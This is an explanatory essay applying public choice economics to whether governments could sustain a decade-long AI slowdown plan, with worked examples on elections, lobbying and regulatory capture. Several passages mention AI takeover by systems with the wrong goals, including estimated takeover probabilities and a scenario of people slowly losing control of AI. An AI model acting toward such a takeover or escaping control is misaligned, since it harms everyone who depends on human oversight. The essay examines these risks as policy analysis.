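# Can governments follow a long-range AI governance plan? Public choice and the record of long-term policy

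## What a long-range AI plan asks of a government

In 2026, researchers, company employees and chief executives proposed several ways for governments to control how fast firms build more capable artificial intelligence. The proposals vary in ambition, and the more demanding ones work only if governments keep to them for a decade or longer, through several elections and under leaders who had no part in the original decision. Economists and political scientists have argued since at least the 1960s about whether governments can sustain policies for that long, and long-range policies in other fields provide evidence.

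The most detailed of the proposals is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit, published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, until about 2040. *AI 2040*, whose six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030. It presents the plan as a year-by-year story, intended as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

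### The timetable of Plan A

*AI 2040* dates the agreement to 2029, after a presidential campaign in which AI is the biggest issue. The new president proposes cooperation and China accepts. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto 2026), a guide to the scenario, explains that the first year relies on crude measures that each side can check. Owners of large data centres and makers of AI chips declare their big purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training runs stop, but companies keep running existing models for customers. The declarations start with firms that have bought about $100 million worth of chips and extend within a year to holdings of about $18 million. By the end of 2029 each government is confident that the other hides no more than about 1 percent of its computing power.

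Research restarts in 2030 under a capability ceiling, an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may be at a given time. Alexander (2026), who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed co-author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. Developers make almost all their research public, so that dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. In 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, the ceiling stops rising. Researchers then spend about five years using these systems to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people want. The systems are kept inside guarded data centres during this period. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits and a careful advance to superintelligence begins.

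The plan's schedule is about one decade rather than three partly for political reasons. Alexander names the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. He also expects that a secret project running on the few chips that inspectors miss would become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years, and that better hardware would eventually let small laboratories train dangerous systems. The schedule of "maybe a decade or so" that Larsen described to Axios' *First look* (2026) is therefore a compromise between the time that safety research needs and the time that an agreement can be expected to last. If alignment takes longer, the deal will have to survive more elections.

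### What each stage costs a politician

The president who signs in 2029 wins office in November 2028. From then to the end of 2040, Americans vote in three more presidential elections and six congressional ones, with every House seat on the ballot each time and every Senate seat twice. The Constitution bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, so the signer leaves by January 2037, when the pause is barely two years old, and at least one successor has to sustain it.

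| Stage | What the US government must do | Why that is hard | Federal elections in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029: the deal | Halt new training runs; admit Chinese inspectors to US data centres | Costs begin at once; the danger is still a forecast | None |
| 2030–34: rising ceiling | Hold US firms below what they could build; make them publish their research | The leading firms lose their lead, partly to Chinese rivals | 2030, 2032 (presidential), 2034 |
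| 2035–39: pause | Keep the ceiling still while expert-level AI is earning large sums | Any firm or party can promise more growth by lifting it | 2036 (presidential), 2038 |
| 2040: release | Certify that it is safe to go further | The officials who certify answer for a decision taken eleven years before | 2040 (presidential) |

The government would be restraining some of the richest firms in history. In the scenario's 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Investors would have paid for them expecting the firms to train ever larger models, and the government would then forbid much of that training.

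It is less obvious how much the first president has to trust the later ones. Suppose she expects her successor to cancel the agreement in 2033. By then American firms will have published their methods and Chinese firms will have had four years to catch up, and nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. The United States would have made the sacrifices the plan requires and gained only part of the safety. The plan offers some protection against this. It steers progress towards larger data centres, which a government can switch off, and away from better algorithms. Alignment research finished before the agreement collapsed would also remain useful. Even so, the value of signing in 2029 depends heavily on what people not yet in office will do, and China's leaders also have to guess what future American governments will do.

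The plan offers benefits as well as sacrifice. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still grow at an unprecedented pace during the slowdown, and Hamamoto's summary has US output rising about 50 percent in 2032, a presidential election year. From the early 2030s, the scenario also includes a citizen's dividend, a regular equal payment to every citizen out of AI-generated wealth. If such growth arrived on time, politicians who kept to the plan would have something to show voters well before 2040. But a president in 2029 could hardly count on a year of such growth. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes one.

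### The authors' own odds

Plan A's six authors think governments are unlikely to adopt it. Hamamoto takes the figures from a supplement in which one of them, Eli Lifland, compares the plan with its alternatives. Five of the six put the chance that Plan A happens at 3 to 15 percent and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50 percent, and each rates the race as the most likely course. They favor Plan A because they expect a better outcome if governments do try it. Lifland's median estimate is a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by AI with the wrong goals under Plan A, compared with 25 percent under the race, though he describes himself as "very much not confident" in the precise numbers.

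Another estimate bears more directly on whether governments would stick to the plan. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes the plan's political realism and reports that the plan's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Spread evenly, that is a risk of about 6 percent a year, or 23 percent in each four-year presidential term. If the 48 percent applies to a deal already in force, and the 3 to 15 percent covers any deal that gets started, then the chance that Plan A both starts and stays in good order for ten years is between about 1.5 and 8 percent. All of these numbers are informed guesses, and the even spread is surely wrong, since the danger would be greatest around changes of leadership. But on Friedman's figure, people who favour the plan and have studied it closely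 give it about an even chance of lasting ten years in good order once begun.

### The shorter proposals of 2026

Other proposals of the same year ask for less at the outset. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request that the US government help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatories (Willison 2026). OpenAI supported the aim in a statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that placed the need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A politician can easily agree to this because it funds research and diplomacy now and leaves the harder decision of whether to slow AI development to whoever holds office when the time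 comes.

In August the AI Futures Project published tentative ideas for domestic regulation, reasoning that domestic rules might come first and lead to an international agreement. Two of these ideas would not require China's agreement. One, in Hamamoto's account, is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The other is to reserve a share of computing power, perhaps 25 percent, for safety work that outsiders can see.

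Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further towards legislation on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a draft framework based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable versions of themselves without human involvement), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also put off the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are much shorter than Plan A's, which last years. Congress may become more receptive to regulation.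 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows. The proposal closely resembles Plan A's ceiling, except that companies would make the agreement instead of governments.

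These proposals avoid the grand bargain with Beijing and most of the early expense, but they still have to last a long time. A speed limit has to hold for as long as somebody could profit by breaking it, and a limit that rises only with proof of safety has no natural end date. For such rules to work, later Congresses and presidents will have to keep enforcing them against firms that have grown richer in the meantime.

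### Public choice and four of its ideas

Public choice is the study of politics that assumes voters, politicians, officials and lobbyists respond to their own incentives, as people do in markets. Its founding text is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They assumed that someone who weighs costs and benefits when buying a house still does so as a legislator, when the benefits include re-election, but they did not assume that politicians are crooks.

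Much of the book concerns how to choose a voting rule. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person who must pick a rule before knowing which future votes she will lose. Let *n* be the number of people whose consent the rule requires. The cost that other people's decisions may impose on her, *E(n)*, falls as *n* rises and reaches zero when everyone must consent. The cost of reaching a decision, *D(n)*, rises with *n* because each extra person can hold out for a better bargain. The best rule minimizes *E(n) + D(n)*, and it need not be a simple majority. A long-range AI plan raises this trade-off twice, once in choosing the rule for adopting the plan and again in choosing the rule for ending it, and the two rules may require different numbers of people to agree.

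Four ideas from public choice and related economics matter most for such a plan. One is rational ignorance, a voter's reasonable choice not to study policy because one vote almost never decides an election. A woman buying a refrigerator reads the reviews because her choice settles which one she gets, but she may vote for a school board without knowing the candidates' names. If better government would be worth $10,000 to her and her vote has one chance in ten million of deciding the result, the expected return on an evening's study is a tenth of a cent. That gives her little reason to read Plan A, which runs to 90 pages before its supplements.

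A small group has more reason to lobby when each member has a lot at stake. Suppose a city caps the number of taxi licences, so that 500 licence-holders gain $20,000 a year each and half a million passengers lose $24 each in higher fares. The passengers lose $12 million in total and the licence-holders gain only $10 million, yet it is the licence-holders who hire a lobbyist and attend the council meeting. This pattern is called concentrated benefits and diffuse costs: a few people each gain enough from a policy to lobby for it, while many people each lose too little to resist. A capability ceiling reverses the pattern. Its costs fall on a few AI and chip companies and its benefits are spread over everyone, including people too young to vote, so we should expect well-organised opposition and scattered support.

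A policy can also fail without lobbying or ignorance if what is best for the government to announce today is no longer best to carry out later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. For example, a teacher announces an exam so that her students will study. Once they have studied, the exam has served its purpose, and she would save a weekend of marking by cancelling it. If the students foresee this, they do not study. A promise in 2029 to hold the ceiling still in 2035 has the same problem. By 2035 the systems at the ceiling would be producing great wealth, no catastrophe would have happened, and one more small increase would look harmless. Companies that expect the increase will build data centres for it in advance and then press for permission to use them.

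The usual remedy is a commitment device, an arrangement such as an independent agency or a treaty that makes a policy harder to abandon. Plan A, for example, proposes that China build new data centres in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, so that a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose the machines. This threat deters a government from cheating alone, but it doesn't stop an American president and a Chinese leader, both under pressure to deliver growth, from agreeing to raise the ceiling faster than is safe.

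### Four positions, five questions

People who accept most of this still draw four different conclusions. Some see elections as the obstacle, because voters reward what they can see soon and office-holders will therefore neglect prevention or drop it. Others worry more about organised interests, which need not defeat a plan if they can rewrite it. A third group disagrees with both, arguing that governments regularly bind their successors through agencies, treaties and laws that are hard to undo, and could do so again. A fourth group argues that a crisis would change what voters and politicians want, so incentives observed in ordinary times are a poor guide. Plan A largely takes this last position.

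Each position rests on claims that evidence can test. Do voters punish governments that impose costs now for benefits later? Which long-range programmes did later politicians undo, and who gained? Which programmes survived changes of governing party, and what protected them? What have governments done with the AI rules they have adopted since 2023? Would payments to citizens from AI wealth win lasting support for a safety plan, or would voters take the money and stop supporting the plan?

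## Why elections may favour quick benefits over long plans

*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) grants that AI companies may be putting the world at risk but argues against giving governments more control over the technology. Most of the harm from an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently wrecks its prospects, would fall outside any single country's borders and after today's office-holders have left. Because that harm hardly affects the next election, Tabarrok expects governments to ignore it. He points out that they already borrow trillions that later taxpayers must repay, and subsidise fossil fuels rather than adopt a carbon tax. He expects them to accept long-term global danger from AI in exchange for short-term national advantage, above all military advantage.

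The point about borders is weaker than it looks, because even a US government that cared only about Americans would have some 340 million people to protect. Federal agencies value each life saved at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of a disaster that kills everyone is worth about $34 trillion in American lives alone, roughly a year of US output. If a government neglects a risk this large, it must have some reason besides most of the victims being foreign.

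The claim that elections favour quick benefits has more support. Horwitz (2021), in *Political Problems Are Policy Problems*, recalls that after the Second World War economists advised governments to borrow in recessions and run surpluses in good years. The US federal government has run a deficit almost every year since, even in booms, because members of Congress could win votes by borrowing but not by repaying. Horwitz concludes that a proposal has to suit the incentives of the politicians who pass it, or they will change it until it does. Economists have built several models of how elections could favour quick benefits, which differ on whether voters have to be foolish for this to happen.

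### Voters who look back

Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) supplied the starting assumptions that parties choose policies to win elections and that most voters remain rationally ignorant of those policies. Voters who haven't studied the policies can still follow the simple rule of keeping the government if life has gone well lately.

Nordhaus (1989), in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, restates a theory he first published in 1975. In this theory, a government can lower unemployment now by accepting higher inflation, some of which comes later. Voters judge the government on what has already happened and do not forecast. The government therefore fights inflation soon after taking office and stimulates the economy as the election approaches, so that unemployment falls before the vote and much of the inflation comes after it. Over many elections,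 the country settles into high inflation.

Suppose voters give full weight to the year before an election, half as much to the year before that, and so on, and no weight to anything after polling day. A loss in the first year of a four-year term then counts one-eighth as much as an equal gain in the last year. On these weights, Plan A starts at a good time, because it halts training in 2029, the first year of a presidency and three years before the next presidential election. The pause from 2035 to 2039 is timed much worse, because its costs run through the elections of 2036 and 2038 and its main benefit comes after 2040.

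Economists have had trouble finding Nordhaus's cycle in practice. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* reports little support from studies of contemporary elections, although a model by the economist Ray Fair, using little more than growth and inflation, correctly predicted the winning party in 15 of 16 presidential elections. Alesina, Cohen and Roubini did find a jump in inflation after elections, which they attributed either to loose monetary and fiscal policy beforehand or to governments delaying increases in indirect taxes and state-controlled prices until after the vote. Nordhaus thought a clear pattern unlikely, since institutions differ and voters learn to spot manipulation. Voters do seem to react to recent conditions, but governments seem not to be very good at timing a boom to coincide with an election.

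### Voters who are not fooled

A short horizon can survive even when voters reason well. Rogoff (1987), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, models a leader who divides resources between services that voters see at once and investment whose results they see only one period later. The leader's budget is

*g + k = τ + ε*

where *g* is visible services, *k* is investment, *τ* is taxes and *ε* is the leader's competence, which works like extra money. Voters want a competent leader but cannot observe *ε* before they vote. They see only taxes and services.

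Suppose two leaders each collect taxes of 10. The capable one adds 3 through good management and has 13 to use, while the weak one adds 1 and has 11. If the capable leader provides services of 9 and invests 4, the weak leader can provide the same services, invest 2 and pass for capable. To prevent this, the capable leader raises services to 10.5 before an election and invests only 2.5. A weak leader who matched those services would have only 0.5 left to invest. Rogoff assumes that leaders are entirely selfish but live under their own policies like everyone else, so the weak leader would lose more from such low investment than they would gain from a better chance of re-election. In the full model, the capable leader also cuts taxes.

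Voters and leaders in this model are rational, and the leaders are no more selfish than the voters. Voters correctly work out who is capable. The weak leader follows the best available policy, while the capable one neglects investment. Rogoff even argues that the waste may be worth accepting, because voters learn something useful from it. A law that stopped leaders from changing the budget before elections could deprive voters of that information, and a partial ban could push leaders into more wasteful ways of showing their ability.

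In Rogoff's model, leaders neglect investment only in election years. In other years they gain nothing by skimping, because voters will see the results before they next vote. Voters cannot count on seeing the results of alignment research that soon. Work finished in 2033 might prove its worth in 2040, or might prevent a disaster that nobody ever learns was coming. Rogoff does not model investment that stays hidden for longer than a term, but the same logic suggests that leaders would have some reason to skimp on it every year.

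### Spending before a rival can

Governments also have a reason to favour the present if they may lose the next election. Alesina and Tabellini (1990), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, model parties that alternate in office and disagree about what to fund. Suppose one party cares only about defence and its rival only about schools. The defence party has 200 to spend over two terms and can borrow from the second to spend in the first. If it is certain to stay in office, it spends 100 in each. Otherwise, the money it leaves may go to schools, which it does not value. If the value of defence spending rises with its logarithm, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last, the party does best by spending 200/(1 + *p*) in the first term, where *p* is its chance of re-election. It spends 125 if *p* is 0.6 and 154 if *p* is 0.3. In Alesina and Tabellini's general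 model, debt likewise grows as the parties disagree more and as the government's chance of re-election falls.

Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, reach a similar result for parties that disagree about how much to spend. A conservative government that wants a small state expects its successor to want a larger one. Leaving debt forces the successor to spend less than it would like. If the conservative government is stubborn enough, as the paper defines the term, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power.

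A capability ceiling resembles savings because it stores up growth that a later government can release. In 2036 the party in power could keep the ceiling and let the winner of the election enjoy the boom from lifting it, or it could lift the ceiling itself and spend the proceeds on its own priorities. Lifting it looks better the more the party expects to lose and the more it dislikes its rival's plans for the money. But the comparison with debt holds only for the wealth. Both parties want their voters to stay alive, so a government still values a safer world when its rival inherits it.

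### A plan that costs 1 and returns 4

An office-holder may reject a plan that is worthwhile for society because she might not be in office when the benefits arrive. Suppose a plan costs 1 now and returns 4 in twelve years. She has a 0.6 chance of keeping office after each four-year term and counts the return only if she is still there to take the credit. She therefore values it at 4 × 0.6³ = 0.86, less than the cost, and rejects the plan. A society that discounts the future at 3 percent a year values the same return at 4/1.03¹², or about 2.8, and accepts it.

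The office-holder's refusal depends heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out ordinary discounting for her. Including it would lower her figure from 0.86 to 0.61.

| Assumption | Value of the return to the decision-maker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.86 | Refuse |
| Chance of surviving each term is 0.7 | 1.37 | Accept |
| Return comes in eight years | 1.44 | Accept |
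| Return comes in four years | 2.40 | Accept |
| Term limit removes her after eight years | 0 | Refuse |
| Voters credit her with only half the return | 0.43 | Refuse |
| She gives a return after she leaves one-tenth of its full weight | 1.18 | Accept |
| A party decides, with an even chance of governing in year twelve | 2.00 | Accept |

In the original example, a survival chance of 0.63 would be enough to change the answer. The two-term limit matters much more, because a president who wants only credit in office gains nothing from a return in year twelve. Members of Congress have no such limit. A House member in a safe seat, with a 0.9 chance of winning each two-yearly election, has a 0.53 chance of winning six in a row and values the return at 2.1. On this reasoning, members of Congress have the longest horizons in Washington, and legislation is a better basis for a plan than a president's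 signature.

The example also assumes that the whole cost comes at the start. That makes the plan hard to adopt but easy to continue, because an office-holder in year eight faces no further costs and is one election away from a return that she values at 2.4. Under Plan A, a government that holds the ceiling gives up growth every year, and the amount rises as the systems improve. Suppose that holding the ceiling for the last four years costs another 3. The office-holder in year eight then abandons the plan because 3 is more than 2.4, even though her predecessors have already borne most of the cost.

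### Why the theory predicts transfers

The office-holder could instead send her 1 to voters as cheques two months before an election. Society gains nothing, since taxpayers lose what the recipients receive. But if the recipients are grateful and the taxpayers hardly notice, she gets close to 1 in credit at once, compared with 0.86 from the plan. She may therefore choose the cheques even where the country would gain far more from the plan.

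Transfers are useful before elections because they are immediate and visible, and recipients know who provided them. A government can also direct them to the groups whose votes it needs. *Pork Barrel Cycles* (Drazen and Eslava, 2006) shows why a sensible voter might reward such transfers. A farmer who receives a grant before an election does not know whether the government is buying her vote or really wants to help farmers. If it does want to help them, it may continue after the election, so she has reason to support it even if she suspects a bribe.

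An averted disaster has none of these advantages. Nobody can identify the people who were saved. If the plan works, the disaster that would have best shown it was necessary never happens, and opponents can say that the danger was imaginary. The government also cannot reserve the benefit for marginal districts, and the plan protects a senator who voted against it as much as one who voted for it. So if a plan contains both a capability ceiling and a citizen's dividend, the theory predicts that politicians will defend the dividend and neglect the ceiling.

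*FP! Week In Review #41*, a July 2026 newsletter, doubts that the boom *AI 2040* expects in the 2030s would solve this. It notes that employment falls to 12 percent in the same scenario, and regards an intense public backlash as certain. Voters who lost their jobs in such a boom would have more reason to care about the payments than to credit the government for growth.

### Competition, parties and children

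The economist Donald Wittman made the best-known case against this kind of pessimism, most fully in *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995). He argued that competition works on politicians much as it works on firms. Caplan, an economist who became one of his main critics, summarises the argument in lecture notes as the claim that theories of political failure need at least one strong and implausible assumption, such as extremely stupid voters or a serious lack of competition.

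In the worked example, a rival can challenge an incumbent who refuses a plan worth 2.8 at a cost of 1 by promising to adopt it. Most voters expect to be alive in twelve years, so the promise can win votes, and the incumbent has to match it to keep her job. She then gets her reward in votes when she adopts the plan, so the voters' horizon matters and her chance of surviving three elections does not. Nordhaus makes a related point about what he calls ultrarational voters, who know what the parties know and look ahead. A government cannot win their support with a boom that they will have to pay for later.

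Wittman's argument therefore depends on how well voters judge promises about the future. *From Friedman to Wittman*, Caplan's published reply, argues that Wittman accepted voter rationality too quickly, because surveys and other evidence show that many people hold systematically biased beliefs about politics and especially economics. Shared biases do not cancel out across millions of votes as random mistakes tend to, so competition drives politicians to act on them. Boudreaux objects to comparing democracy with private-property markets, because buyers, unlike voters, pay for their own mistakes. AI adds a further difficulty because voters learn about inflation or schools from repeated experience but may get only one experience of superintelligence. Wittman has since changed his mind about American democracy, his main subject. In *Wittman Versus the Last 25 Years of American Democracy*, Caplan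 found him so disillusioned that Caplan ended up defending Wittman's earlier position.

Parties have somewhat more reason than their leaders to plan ahead. A leader has to win three elections in a row to be in office in year twelve, but her party can lose two of them and come back, which is why the table gives the party a value of 2. Parties also want things besides office. Nordhaus likens the view that politicians care only about winning to the view that lawyers care only about winning cases, which overlooks the 90 percent of criminal cases that end in a plea bargain. Still, a long plan wins a party votes only if voters remember who started it. In a polarised country, a party that thinks decades ahead will also consider what its rival might do with the wealth.

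Tabarrok adds that private firms look further ahead than governments do. A retiring farmer has no use for next year's soil but will not exhaust it, because a buyer pays less for a ruined farm. A departing politician has nothing comparable to sell. The argument holds for the farmer's own land, but a buyer does not pay more because the farmer kept pesticide out of a neighbour's well. An AI company's share price likewise reflects its future profits and only those harms to others that a court or legislature can make it pay for, and no courts would exist after an extinction. The farmer example therefore does not show that companies would handle this risk better than a short-sighted government, and Tabarrok accepts that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

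The last reply is that people care about what happens after a politician's term. The commenter cousin_it told Tabarrok that voters' interests extend beyond the next election and that democracy works to the extent that representatives serve those interests. Another commenter, Seth Herd, pointed out that selfish officials have children and grandchildren. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2017) give this some theoretical support. They find that people's concern for the generations next to their own can tilt an elected government's choices towards the future, though later governments may undo the result. In the worked example, modest concern is enough to reverse the office-holder's refusal. She accepts the plan if she gives a return after her departure a little over 4 percent of its full weight, or about 18 percent if she also discounts at 3 percent a year.

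### If the danger is a few years away

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, asked Tabarrok in 2024 whether he simply expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to be a decade or more away. The argument is weakest on this point. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without a deal, during the first term of the president who took office in 2029. By the table's calculation, a return within four years is worth 2.4 to her, not counting her own survival, which she would want whether or not voters gave her credit. Herd's reply therefore becomes stronger as the danger gets closer, provided the president believes in it.

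A near danger strengthens Wittman's reply much less, because it gives challengers little time to build a campaign around it and voters little time to learn about it. The long life of parties hardly affects a decision whose results will arrive within one presidency, though it could still matter for the pause in the late 2030s.

A president in 2037 would be in a similar position to the one who signed. If lifting the ceiling quickly led to an AI takeover, she would be among the victims, so her short term would not explain a decision to lift it. She would more likely lift it because, after eight quiet years, she believed the risk was small. Tabarrok's argument applies in full only if the damage is slow, for example if people lose control of AI systems over two or three decades and no single president sees much of it happen.

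A shorter plan would depend less on successors, and one president could start and finish a one-year pause. Kokotajlo told Tabarrok's readers that such a pause, at about the time of artificial general intelligence, might bring half the benefit of a ten-year pause, though he called this an initial guess. In the same discussion Matthew Barnett, who was sceptical of pauses, noted that about 0.7 percent of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, he calculated, a year's delay would benefit people now alive only if it cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points.

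At that rate, a ten-year delay has to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points to be worthwhile for voters who care nothing for later generations. Lifland's estimates for Plan A imply a cut of 47 points, so even these voters would want the plan if they believed the estimates. Barnett put the total risk at not much above 10 percent, so the same delay would have to remove about two-thirds of it.

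## Why organised interests may rewrite the plan

Suppose elections did produce a president who wanted a capability ceiling and a Congress willing to pass one. The law would run to hundreds of pages of definitions, permit rules, inspection schedules and exemptions, and hardly any voters would read them. AI companies, professional associations and government departments would read the parts that affected them and lobby to change them. Public choice theory predicts that these groups will change a plan to serve their own purposes, both while Congress drafts it and for as long as it runs.

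### Who organises, and what they ask for

The economist Mancur Olson asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups lobby while others with as much at stake do not. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry and a successful campaign for it costs $50 million. If the industry has five equal firms, each gains $200 million, and any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. If it has a thousand, each gains $1 million and waits for the others to pay. Olson argued that large groups organise mainly when they can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as insurance or professional standing. The frontier AI industry is close to the five-firm case. The people a ceiling would protect are the largest possible group, and nobody can offer them a members-only benefit.

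George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply in return for votes and money. An industry may ask for a subsidy, but it may prefer rules that keep out newcomers or hamper substitutes. Stigler's evidence included the limits that American states put on truck loads in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, though the same load wears the road equally in both cases.

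Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), pointed out that a politician who gives an industry everything it wants will lose the votes of its customers. In his model, a politician's support is *M(p, π)*, which falls as the price *p* that customers pay increases and rises as the industry's profit *π* increases. She raises the price until any further increase would lose her as much support from customers as it would gain her from the industry. The resulting price is between the competitive and monopoly levels.

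The same reasoning suggests that a politician would set a capability ceiling somewhat too high. Let *h* be how far her ceiling exceeds the one safety researchers recommend. Suppose the firms' support rises by 2*h* and the public's falls by *h*², because voters hardly notice a small excess but are alarmed by a large one. She maximises 2*h* − *h*² and chooses *h* = 1. If voters care four times as much, she maximises 2*h* − 4*h*² and chooses *h* = 0.25. Public concern narrows the gap but does not close it, because the first small increase loses her almost no votes. Plan A's ceiling rises in steps, so the firms could make this bargain again at each step.

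Such bargains can pass even when they make the country poorer, as the cap on taxi licences did. For example, a law might require a lawyer to check every will or lease that an AI drafts. If 100,000 lawyers each earn $6,000 more a year, they gain $600 million. If 130 million households each pay $7 more, they lose $910 million. The lawyers' association can run a $10 million campaign for $100 a member. The households could match it for about 8 cents each, but nobody organises the collection.

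Laws that benefit organised interests usually come with a public-spirited argument, and the economist Bruce Yandle explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists wanted the state to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public, and the two groups never had to meet. Profit-seekers often care most about the details of a rule. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, federal rules in effect made new coal plants install scrubbers even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups got a strict-looking standard, and mines producing high-sulphur eastern coal kept customers who might have switched to cleaner western coal.

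The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who want rules that shut out competitors as the bootleggers. Andreessen has an interest of his own, because his firm invests in AI start-ups, which would bear much of the burden of a licensing system. A rule can still be good even if bootleggers support it, since a ceiling could save many lives while also enriching someone.

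### One regulator, many petitioners

The groups whose work AI threatens may be a more troublesome lobby than AI companies. Ball (2025), a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that regulators tend to defer to firms that understand the technology better than they do, which can happen without corruption. But he notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules against competitors in recent decades, and he worries more about threatened groups such as schools and universities, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and the media. A central regulator with broad powers would give all of them one place to ask for protection. They might demand, for example, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their own work.

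This is a good argument against an agency with a vague mandate to govern AI. It is weaker against an agency that only sets a ceiling on training, because such an agency could do little for lawyers who want to keep the business of drafting wills. Professional groups can also seek protection without a central regulator, as in Ball's example of a human-review requirement, which comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. Ball would rather have elected legislators settle such conflicts openly, but Olson's theory gives no reason to think that lawyers would be less successful in a legislature than in an agency.

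Ball also worries that Congress will create a regulator and then underfund it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, has enforced export controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. Both parties have often supported the controls, yet Ball reports that the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly, relied on outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut in 2025. Under Plan A, officials would have to track chips across the whole economy and inspect Chinese data centres. An industry that failed to stop the law could still get much of what it wanted by keeping the inspectors few and badly equipped, and few voters follow an agency's budget.

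### Whether rival certifiers would do better

Ball's alternative is a market in regulation, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. AI developers could choose a body, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. The certificate would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The bodies would compete on cost and method, and Ball expects them to adopt new technology faster than a government agency would.

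Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a certifier that negligently overlooks violations, and all its clients would lose their legal protection at once. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But with only a handful of leading developers, one body might certify three of the top five. The commission could then punish it only by exposing all three to lawsuits, and they would lobby together to prevent that.

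An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who picks the auditor. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the plants cut their pollution. Ball's commission could assign certifiers in the same way, but developers could then no longer choose among them, and that choice drives the competition he wants.

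In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), Zhang criticises AI proposals that list the failings of real companies and then assume a government without any. Private certifiers deserve the same scrutiny. Ball suggests divestment rules for them and limits on staff from the industry, but concedes that the system could still succumb to corruption or inertia. Its narrow remit and private funding would avoid some of the problems of a central agency, but it could not enforce a capability ceiling because developers join voluntarily. A firm could leave if it expected to earn more by exceeding the ceiling than it would lose in lawsuits.

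### Krier's case against a large plan

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and previously worked for the UK government, objects to drawing up any large plan in advance. The AI Futures Project quotes his criticism at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier argues that sensible government strategies keep options open, whereas Plan A commits governments to detailed steps in a field that nobody can predict well enough. He prefers the trial and error by which societies have usually adapted to new technology, with precautionary rules in a few areas such as biosecurity. He says people learn about AI by building it and would know far less today if development had stopped at GPT-2, a language model from 2019. He also fears that a state able to control research and computing power would abuse that ability.

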